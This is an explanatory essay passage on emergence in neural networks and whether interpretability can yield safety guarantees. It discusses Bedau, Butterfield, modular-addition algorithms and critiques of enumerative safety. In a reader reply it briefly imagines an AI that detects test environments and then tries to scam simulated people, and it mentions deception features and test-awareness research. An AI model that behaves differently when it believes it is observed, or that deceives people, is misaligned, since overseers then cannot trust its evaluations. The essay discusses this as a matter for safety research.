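Very wide networks are also easier to analyse. With one way of scaling the starting weights, the hidden activations hardly change during training as the width grows towards infinity, and a standard formula gives the trained network's outputs. But because the activations hardly change, the network learns no new features. A different scaling does allow features to form. It also makes the best learning rate for a narrow model work well for a much wider one, so engineers can tune the learning rate on the narrow model before they train the wider one.

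The most widely known results are scaling laws, which describe how a model's average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as its size, data or training computation increases. If the exponent for computation were 0.1, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by about 21%. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents from the data and the architecture. People estimate them by training smaller models, then extend the curve to predict a larger model's loss, so they have not derived that loss in Bedau's sense.

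Simon and colleagues also admit that there is no unified solvable model of deep, non-linear learning, and they call theories that track individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless". They compare their approach to the gas laws, which relate pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any molecule. Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the same comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique. In an artificial network, the neurons in a layer are usually interchangeable before training, since their weights come from the same random distribution. They specialise during training, and theories of very wide networks can describe this as a change in the whole population of neurons, but so far only for fairly simple tasks.

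The comparison with gases works best for averages, such as loss and accuracy. A theory could correctly predict that all of Summers and Dinneen's networks would reach about 90% accuracy without predicting which images each would get wrong, let alone how. Deriving a mechanism is easier if training produces much the same one every time. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that large networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, come to represent their inputs in similar ways, though they add that how similar depends on the measure used. Kwok and colleagues, however, found internal differences between networks that had started out identical except for a tiny change.

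For language models, researchers have so far derived only average behavior. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that statistics averaged over a large body of text are enough to describe much of a model's path early in training. They also describe how the average activations for each word change from layer to layer. But these averages cannot show how a model treats the same word differently in different contexts. Nobody has yet derived from a body of training text that a model would use a feature for Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

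## Conceptual emergence and higher-level explanation

An explanation of how a language model gets from a prompt about Dallas to the answer "Austin" includes the concept of Texas, which is not part of the definition of a weight or a neuron. Someone could trace the same output through every multiplication without using that concept. French and Thomas (2015) write in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure* that neural-network models of human thinking often gave little insight beyond the "(non-)explanation" that changes in the weights had produced the outcome.

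In The Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys writes that conceptual emergence occurs when people can understand or effectively represent a phenomenon only by introducing "a different representational apparatus". Because this definition depends on what people need for understanding, a phenomenon can be conceptually emergent even if its derivation is short.

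Humphreys also distinguishes opaque representations, which people cannot interpret, from transparent ones, which they can. A CT scanner, for example, records a sinogram, a pattern that most people cannot read. A mathematical transformation turns it into a recognisable image of the scanned object, without any new measurement. He thinks one way to explain conceptual emergence is to make opaque representations transparent in this way.

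### Edges and combinations of edges

Humphreys applies the idea to convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. They seemed to him good candidates for emergence because their layers resemble levels, each layer represents the image in a new way, and each layer's representation can be treated as autonomous even though it depends on the layer before. At first, nobody understood well why these networks succeeded, because their inner representations were opaque.

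Researchers then built a second network that maps the activity in a layer back to pixels, which shows what the layer responds to. The first layer takes in pixels and represents edges. The next takes in edges and represents combinations of edges, and so on up to a label for the whole image. Humphreys concludes that this compositionality "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring".

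His conclusion is reasonable if emergence requires the connection between layers to be mysterious. But people still need the concept of an edge, because they could not see from a list of pixel values what different edges have in common. Similarly, in the two-input network, "exactly one input is on" is a new concept that none of the hidden neurons detects, yet it is easy to build from "at least one" and "not both". By Humphreys's definition, such a concept could still be conceptually emergent, even though nothing about it is puzzling.

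### Whether the readable concepts are artefacts

Humphreys leaves open whether the readable representations are really in the network or artefacts of the method that produced them. In reply to a reader, he notes that most image networks learn from human labels, so it may not be surprising that their internal representations match human concepts. A more interesting case would be a network trained without labels whose representations matched no ordinary concept but could still be given a stable interpretation.

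One way to look for artefacts is to repeat the analysis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sets of features that the same method learned from different random starts. With 512 features in each set, 91.8% had a match in the other set, but with 32,768 only 54.5% did. A feature without a match may still describe something real, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activity, but in that case the division depends partly on the method.

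Circuits can depend even more on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two methods that score how much each part of a language model contributes to a task. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits from one of the methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so you would learn more about a circuit from knowing the method than from knowing the task.

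Other results suggest that a stable core remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in five language models under five conditions, three times each. Between 87 and 93% of the connections found under only one condition appeared in just one of the three searches, while 57 to 82% of those found under all five conditions appeared in all three. When this shared core was run alone, it gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did.

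### The glider gun

People might need a higher-level concept only because they cannot follow all the details. Bedau considers this worry about weak emergence, where a property can be derived from the parts but only by simulation. If the behaviour of the whole is just the sum of what the parts do, a higher-level explanation might be only a convenience.

He answers with two streams of gliders in the Game of Life. In one, a messy collection of cells happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. Only the history of each cell explains this stream. In the other, the same six gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that releases a new glider every 46 steps. The history of each cell explains this stream too, but so does the fact that the pattern is a gun.

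The higher-level explanation would still hold if many details had been different. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have sent out six more. A different gun that fires the same gliders would have produced the same stream. A trace of the actual cells doesn't show what would have happened in these other cases. Bedau concludes that higher-level explanations of the accidental stream are at most a convenience, while the gun is an objective structure in the world. He calls cases like the gun robust weak emergence.

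The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that such regularities reduce to the rules for the cells, because they are logical or mathematical constructions out of them. Bedau replies that the patterns that count as glider guns are too varied for such a reduction. Neither philosopher attributes to the gun any power that its cells lack.

The example is also in some tension with Bedau's own definition. As with a lone glider, simulating one cycle of the gun is enough to work out its distant future. If nothing gets in the way, the gun will have released 1,000 more gliders after 46,000 steps. The accidental stream has no such shortcut. The feature that gives the gun a higher-level explanation also makes its distant future easier to derive, and so less weakly emergent.

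### Algorithms and coincidences in networks

Many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm, just as many patterns of cells can be glider guns. In the two-input network, doubling the weights into h1 and halving its output weight leaves every output the same. The explanation "it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are" covers both versions. By contrast, Jordan found an image that networks got right with some random seeds and wrong with others. When one of those networks gets the image right, there may be no explanation beyond its particular weights.

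A glider gun explains why gliders appear, but not why the gun exists. Some of Bedau's other examples explain why a result was almost bound to happen. During a transit strike, so many people drive that traffic density passes a critical level and causes a jam, regardless of which particular cars are on the road. The equivalent for a neural network is an algorithm that training repeatedly produces from different starting weights.

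Modular addition is the best-documented case, though for a time it looked like a counterexample. One team found networks that seemed to place numbers on a circle and add their angles, an algorithm known as the Clock. Another team reported that a different kind of attention led to a different algorithm, the Pizza, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors. The sum points halfway between the two angles and is shorter when they are further apart.

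Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the supposed Clocks were also Pizzas. In both kinds, neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. The researchers also examined a group of neurons in a Clock and another in a Pizza from the original study. In each group, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The points formed a different shape only in networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention. That shape was a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so theory can also explain the difference between the designs.

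*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that one general algorithm describes how networks with one to four layers, with or without attention, do modular addition. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

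The networks combine approximate clues in a similar way. Suppose a network adds modulo 59 and gives an answer that is off by d a score of cos(2π·f·d/59), where f is a frequency it has learned. The right answer always scores 1. With f = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, so the margin is only 0.006. If the network also uses f = 8 and adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by seven, gets 1.68. The team proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers, and found the same trend in trained networks.

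The particular frequencies vary from run to run, so the algorithm recurs only at a certain level of abstraction. The level matters because a vague enough description will always recur. For example, "it adds correctly" is true of every accurate network but doesn't explain how any of them adds. McCracken and colleagues give a more specific description, which they tested by replacing the neurons in the first layer with ideal waves. Accuracy stayed the same across a wide range of training settings. They also found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the numbers are an exception, because they use all the available frequencies (29 for addition modulo 59). Nobody knows why other networks need so few.

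Other properties vary by chance from one training run to another. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an image if someone can prove that no small change to the image would alter the label it gives. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks trained identically except for the random seed differ greatly in the share of images on which they are certifiably robust. For handwritten digits, networks that were more robust on one set of test images tended to be more robust on another too, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The more robust digit networks had something in their weights that made them more robust in general, even though the training method did not reliably produce it. For the Mars networks, much of the variation came from how particular weights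 happened to suit particular test images.

There is less evidence about language models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four training runs of a small model by mapping how its attention heads relate to different kinds of token. The maps had very similar large-scale structure, including a separate "fin" of spacing tokens. Some details differed, and the researchers do not know why.

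### Emergence that can be deduced

A good enough explanation can make emergence disappear if emergence requires a deduction to fail or to involve a long simulation. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, instead calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, such as the system's own parts. Novel behaviour has features absent from the comparison class, and robust behaviour stays the same under various assumptions about that class. He defines reduction as deducing one theory from another with the help of definitions that connect their vocabularies.

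Butterfield (2011) argues in *Less is Different* that we can deduce novel behaviour by letting some quantity, such as the number of parts, grow without limit. This would reconcile emergence with reduction, which seem to conflict because a valid deduction adds no new content. One of his examples is Henri Poincaré's theorem about roulette.

Take a wheel of circumference 1, divided into N equal arcs that are alternately red and black. The croupier's habits make the wheel more likely to stop in some places than in others. Suppose the stopping point has probability density f, whose slope is never steeper than M.

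1. From a point on a red arc to the matching point on the next black arc, f changes by at most M/N.
2. Each arc has a width of 1/N, so the probabilities of the two arcs differ by at most M/N².
3. There are N/2 such pairs, so the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most M/(2N).

With M = 4 and N = 50, the difference is at most 0.04, so the probability of red is between 48% and 52%. As N grows, both probabilities approach one half.

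The result is robust because it holds for every density that is not too steep, whatever the croupier's habits. We have also just deduced it. Exact equality requires the limit of infinitely many arcs, because for any fixed number, a sufficiently jagged density would make red almost certain. Butterfield regards the approximate equality on real wheels as a weaker but still vivid kind of emergence. He admits that even odds at roulette surprise nobody, though it is surprising that they follow from almost any density.

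By this standard, the algorithm for modular addition is emergent. No single neuron can add two numbers, and the algorithm recurs across many training runs and several network designs. Bedau would call the error limits that Yip and colleagues proved for such networks resultant, because they have a short derivation. Butterfield would not mind the difference, since he doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning and accepts Bedau's as reasonable too. His own definition depends on the choice of comparison class, which he admits can be vague or subjective.

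### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell on language models

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says that a system has emergent properties only if it has a new, shorter description that still predicts what it does. For example, fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking each molecule. Such coarse-grained variables "screen off" the details, meaning that anyone who knows the variables can predict the system's behaviour without the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld's groups of cells met this standard exactly.

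"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids and crystals, many simple, nearly identical parts interact to produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from a rich environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually to fit a vast body of text. The structure behind a model's impressive behaviour may therefore have come from the text rather than from any new organisation inside the network.

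For this reason, they do not accept behaviour alone as evidence of emergence. In a much-cited case they describe, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Such a jump is weak evidence of emergence, because an ordinary program can also fail until its last piece is in place. They want evidence of coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain the ability and screen off the weights and activations. Signs of such variables include compressed representations that the network itself uses, new building blocks for encoding regularities, and success on tasks unlike those in training.

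The clearest case of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues accept involves image recognition. As networks grow, their error on new examples sometimes falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Krakauer and colleagues do not consider this pattern enough on its own, since simple statistical models show it too. But they cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical structure of an image network's weights changes qualitatively at the same peak. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability. For language models, they consider one study's result a candidate, because the model's error dropped as it acquired an internal representation of syntax.

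Krakauer and colleagues are less sure about OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. A later study suggested that the representation was really a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose moves. A critic could ask what evidence would satisfy them, since they also describe the representation as "causally relevant".

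Critics could also object to the weight Krakauer and colleagues give to training when they say that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Their own examples of emergence in knowledge-in systems include flocking birds and the visual system, which evolution shaped over a very long time. No one chooses the internal structure that training produces, either. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2025) argue that people discover the behaviours of these models more often than they engineer them. A commentary hosted by Anthropic describes a "J-space" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resembles the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. Neither the model's architecture nor its training explicitly required one. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that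 a new internal structure is not enough, because someone must also show that it screens off the details.

Networks that do modular addition come close to meeting this demand. A few angles explain their answers, and replacing many of their neurons with ideal waves does not reduce their accuracy. Large language models may be a mixture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes compact circuits that replace memorised facts, but also many different mechanisms working in parallel. A model could then have emergent abilities in some areas and not in others.

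A network can also fail Krakauer and colleagues' test for emergence but pass Bedau's test for weak emergence. If it had only stored a huge number of unrelated facts, it would have no coarse-grained variables to find, and asking it every question might be the quickest way to establish its accuracy. Good coarse-grained variables would make a network emergent under the first test, but they could also provide the shortcut that rules out weak emergence.

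## Consequences for understanding networks from their parts

Mechanistic interpretability breaks a network into components that are "more easily understood than the whole" (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). Researchers hope to find a network's features, learn how they combine, and infer what the network will do on untested inputs.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They found a feature that is active on some apostrophes, while other features respond to the apostrophes in words like "don't" and "we'll". Removing the first feature mainly made "s" less likely as the next token, as in "let's". Someone who knows this can predict the feature's effect in a new sentence if they also know whether it will be active there.

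The inference to new inputs depends on compositionality, the idea that complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones. Simon and colleagues list it among the core assumptions of the field. Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks that, with enough effort, people could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely work from directly but can go back to when checking a result. He expects much of the interesting work to use larger structures built from circuits, so being able to break claims down in this way does not require giving up higher-level concepts.

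### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious form of the promise is enumerative safety, the hope of showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues use this term and credit the idea to earlier work at Anthropic.

The idea is attractive because of the kind of claim that safety requires. Olah wants to be able to say that "a model will never lie". *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) writes claims of this type as

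for every input x and every number of steps s, not Viol(P, x, s)

where Viol(P, x, s) means that the system P breaks the rule on input x within s steps. A single violation refutes the claim, but passing any number of tests does not prove it if some inputs or later steps remain untested. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, whereas a model might have only a billion features. Olah hopes that a complete set of features would give researchers something they could go through one by one and still cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He calls this a vague and highly speculative idea.

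A model that can follow the plot of a crime novel has to represent deception, so looking for a deception feature and hoping to find none would not work as a test of whether a model is safe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet. Changing their activations changed the model's outputs in the expected ways. Even so, the paper warns that the existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and says that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to include the circuits these features belong to.

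Enumerative safety therefore requires showing something like "the deception features never influence what the model tells the user about its own actions". This claim concerns combinations of features, and a billion features form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, before counting larger groups.

A complete list of features might also be the wrong kind of description. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A tool with room for more features might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each label would be accurate, but the list would not show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

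The same essay points out that a network could reliably behave in a certain way without having a feature for that behavior. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small heuristics together produce legal moves, even though no part of it represents the rule for how knights move. If a tendency to deceive worked this way, someone could check every feature and find nothing dangerous.

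### Four cases

How much a list of a network's parts can explain about a behaviour depends on how the behaviour relates to those parts. In the table, "the parts" includes the rules by which they combine, because a list without these rules is not enough in any of the cases.

| The behaviour is | Do the parts suffice? | Could we do without testing? | Could we establish "this model never does X"? |
|---|---|---|---|
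| Resultant | Yes, by a short derivation | Yes, once someone has found the derivation | Yes, if "never X" is itself resultant |
| Weakly emergent, with no higher-level regularity | Only by simulating the network | No | Only by covering every input |
| Weakly emergent, with a higher-level regularity | For exact behaviour, only by simulation | No, but fewer tests may be enough | We could have strong evidence but no practical proof |
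| Strongly emergent | No, even with unlimited time | No | Not from the parts |

One network can appear in several rows, because different facts about it can have different kinds of derivation.

The 20-input parity network never gives a wrong answer, and 21 calculations prove it. Resultant behaviour like this can be derived entirely from the network's parts. People would still want to test whether the chip runs the network correctly and whether X captures what they are worried about. They also have to find the derivation, which may be much harder than following it. The compact proofs for small transformers show that trained networks have some resultant properties, but a guarantee of 95% accuracy is much weaker than a proof that a network is never wrong.

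**Weak emergence without a regularity.** A network that has only memorised unrelated facts could be weakly emergent without having any regularity to find. A complete list of its parts determines every answer, but so does the file of weights, and with either one you still have to run the network to get an answer. People have to rely on samples of a language model's behaviour. If a model passes three million tests on random prompts, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million prompts of the same kind. At that rate, a billion prompts could still produce up to 1,000 failures, and the estimate doesn't cover prompts chosen by an attacker, because they aren't random.

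For a single prompt, a computer can sometimes do better than sampling answers. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that calculates upper and lower limits for the probability that a model's answer follows a given rule. Suppose the rule bans a certain word, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6 as the first token. Then the probability that the answer follows the rule is at most 0.4, and the program can skip every continuation of that word. It checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, usually on a single chip. On a test for toxic language, it found the model Qwen2.5-14B risky on 262 prompts and safe on none. Even if it had found the model safe on every prompt, that would not prove anything about other prompts.

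**Weak emergence with a regularity.** Bedau's glider gun is an example if we ignore how easy a lone gun is to predict. A network might similarly follow a rule such as "when the features for a harmful request are active, it refuses", even though we can determine the exact wording of each refusal only by simulation. Knowing the rule lets us predict refusals on new prompts, but we still need tests to find out where it holds. The claim that the network never breaks the rule then has the same status as the law of 3-3 Life, which people believe because they have seen no exception.

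Knowing the parts can help people find the exceptions to an observed regularity. Olah's example is the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. A theory of molecules can predict when that will happen. Likewise, someone who knows how a model recognises harmful requests might be able to predict which strange spellings it will miss. People who rely on a regularity they have only observed often do not know whether no short proof exists or nobody has found one yet.

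If a network had strongly emergent properties, people would have to observe the whole network and add what they learned to the description of its parts as a new law. Tests could still support predictions from that law, as they do for any law of nature.

Strong emergence would be the worst case for understanding a network from its parts, but it is also the least likely case for the tokens a network writes. The serious threat to enumerative safety is therefore weak emergence, because a guarantee that a network will never behave a certain way must hold for so many inputs. If consciousness is strongly emergent, however, a complete list of features might not reveal whether a model can suffer.

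### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, that the bottom-up approach rests on a mistaken assumption. One of their arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts with countless weak, non-linear connections, and have properties that a smaller number of the same parts would lack.
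2. Scientists understand such systems by starting from higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. Today's AI models are complex systems.
4. Researchers should therefore study them from the top down and not expect to explain them through neurons and circuits.

The second premise is about what is practical, but the conclusion moves from "too hard to predict from the smallest parts" to "unlikely to be understandable from parts". Meteorologists cannot measure every molecule in the atmosphere, whereas interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network if they have the file. Forecasters also calculate the weather from parts, by dividing the air into cells and working out how each affects its neighbours. The weather example is therefore evidence against using very small parts, not against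 using parts in general.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest. A feature is also usually a pattern across many neurons, so the remaining disagreement is whether researchers need to know how such patterns produce one another. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers often don't need to know this, and point out that models tend to keep much of their behaviour when whole layers are removed. This suggests that some regularities do not depend on every part, as in the third row of the table.

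Their other main argument is about length:

1. People can grasp only a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
2. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.
4. So there is unlikely to be an explanation that is both complete and short enough to grasp.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but many useful explanations cover much less. For example, no paragraph could list every number in a telephone directory, but "no number in this directory starts with 999" is a short statement that a computer can prove by reading the directory once. Olah similarly compares a network with a large database, which people can understand through its organisation without knowing every entry. He hopes that features come in families,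 such as "token X in language Y", which would let people understand many features together.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that a compressed explanation loses rare cases. Risks often arise in those cases, and the failed attempt to trace Haiku's refusal of a strangely spelled request for malware supports their concern. An explanation that covers 99.9% of prompts may be excellent science but useless for proving that a model never does something.

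They also cite the field's past results as evidence. A team at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the tools that Cunningham and colleagues used to find features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. These results are a reason to doubt current methods, but they do not show whether better methods would fail too.

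Other critics use the example of water to argue that studying circuits one at a time will miss what matters in a language model. They say that a single molecule does not flow, and that even someone with a perfect model of molecules would have to simulate vast numbers of them to predict what water will do. But fluid dynamics does predict how water flows, so water is an example of emergence with a useful higher-level regularity. Olah accepts the more modest conclusion that researchers should study models at several levels.

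Sometimes the relevant whole is larger than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations describe a model, while people usually deal with a system that may also include search tools, stored files or other models. Understanding each model in a group may not explain what the group does, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

### The argument from computational irreducibility

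Peter S. Park makes a different case in *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022. It concerns future AI systems with general abilities:

1. Biological systems are the best available comparison for large neural networks.
2. Ecosystems are often computationally irreducible, because they contain complicated communities, can create new kinds of state, and have relevant features that are hard to specify in advance.
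3. The same causes will probably make an advanced AI and its environment irreducible.
4. The most efficient way to predict what such an AI will do is then to run it in that exact environment.
5. Studying its circuits is therefore unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan.

The first three steps are an argument by analogy, and Park says only that irreducibility is plausible. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is harder to defend, because it assumes that without a shortcut to detailed behaviour, no useful understanding of the mechanism is possible. Park allows for reliable but limited coarse predictions. His example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring. That explanation does not predict the sex of any particular animal.

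In a paper on ecological forecasting that Park quotes, Beckage and colleagues also separate prediction from explanation. They write that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when irreducibility prevents them from predicting it. For example, after running the R pentomino, we can trace each of its gliders back to the cells that produced it. Similarly, researchers can run a language model on the question about Dallas, find that a feature for Texas was active, and suppress that feature to check whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

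Explaining a failure afterward is of little use if the first failure is a disaster, but if it happens in a test, the explanation may reveal a cause that also operates elsewhere. A reader named Erik made a related point in reply to Park. Nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it worked could predict that it would win. Erik also imagined researchers finding that an AI checks whether it is in a test environment, and that changing the result of this check makes it try to scam simulated people. The researchers would have learned something vital without predicting any of the AI's sentences.

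Park agreed that detailed predictions require running the AI, and replied that research should make these trials less dangerous, as high-security laboratories do for work on viruses. He also remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse predictions.

Park warns against repeating the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons, and blames its failure on irreducibility. However, Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist he quotes, called the goal "radically premature", which would also describe a project that was possible but started too early.

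### Explanatory optimism and machine-readable explanations

People might not understand the derivation of a network's behaviour, even if it is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a network's concepts into those that people already have and those they do not. People might learn some of the unfamiliar ones with good teaching. The rest are "alien concepts", which no explanation could make a human understand. If much of a network's computation depends on alien concepts, its features could be accurate and complete, but we would still be unable to understand them.

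Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence's knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. In both forms, people can use as much time, external memory and other help as they need. The idea resembles universality in computing, where a general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory.

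The principle is still a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the complexity class and offer no argument that either form is true. They argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, and that convincing evidence against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

Alien concepts are a separate problem from weak emergence. A child could understand the rules of the Game of Life, but nobody knows how to find out what the R pentomino eventually does without simulating it. Conversely, a network's accuracy might have a short proof that depends on quantities nobody can understand.

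The modular addition case is encouraging for optimists because researchers came to understand an algorithm that nobody had programmed. But *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that they succeeded only because they could recognise Fourier structure, which mathematicians had studied for two centuries. If a larger network used mathematics that nobody had invented yet, its features might look like noise, and researchers would have trouble telling whether a concept was alien or just new to them.

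A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in their head. The commenter considers a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the model, given plenty of time. This goal is closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by understanding.

On a rival view, a full explanation may exist that only machines can read. Olah compares this possibility to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by having computers check far more cases than people could follow. Olah prefers interpretability that humans can do, partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because he worries about trusting one AI to check the safety of another. He accepts that automation may be necessary, and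 sees a possible compromise in which AI speeds up the research while people verify the important parts.

People can trust a formal proof they cannot follow, even one written by a dishonest AI, because a simple program can check every step. An explanation in ordinary language has no such check. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that tools that translate activations into sentences can hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to reveal.

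Machine-checked proofs would suit enumerative safety well, since the aim is to establish that a network never does X, and the proof doesn't have to give anyone insight. But people would still have to define X exactly, which is hard when X is deception. And if "never X" is weakly emergent, every proof may be too long even for a machine to finish.

### How the laboratories' aims have changed

The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode (an outline of a program written for people to read). In 2025, the largest AI laboratories stated more varied aims.

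Anthropic's published aim for interpretability in 2025 was closer to medical diagnosis than to proof. Amodei wrote that its long-run goal was a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also reported an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, in some cases using interpretability tools. A scan like this could work even if nobody could fully derive a model's behaviour, but detecting "most problems" is a much weaker standard than Olah's "never".

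Amodei argues that we should look inside models because behavioural tests are unreliable when the problem is deceit. He compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. This is a good reason to study a model's parts, even if doing so cannot replace testing.

Google DeepMind changed direction more openly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that it gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders in March 2025. That September, the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised the view of Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team: the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the same interview, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want. He still thinks partial understanding is useful for safety.

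A few months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and that it now measured progress on tasks with clear results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complicated methods.

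Another approach is to try to train networks whose behaviour has short derivations, rather than look for such derivations in ordinary networks, which may not have them. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular simple task. The remaining neurons often matched natural concepts, and the connections between them were easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says that it is still far from explaining the complex behaviour of the most powerful models.

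In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding networks. He argued that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. Both points are reasons to keep pursuing full understanding while other researchers use partial understanding, though neither shows that full understanding is possible.

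As of November 2026, explaining a network's behaviour still did not provide guarantees about it. Barez and colleagues write that when researchers find a mechanism behind a behaviour, they have difficulty telling whether that mechanism is sufficient or just one of several that work together. Blocking it may therefore leave the behaviour in place.
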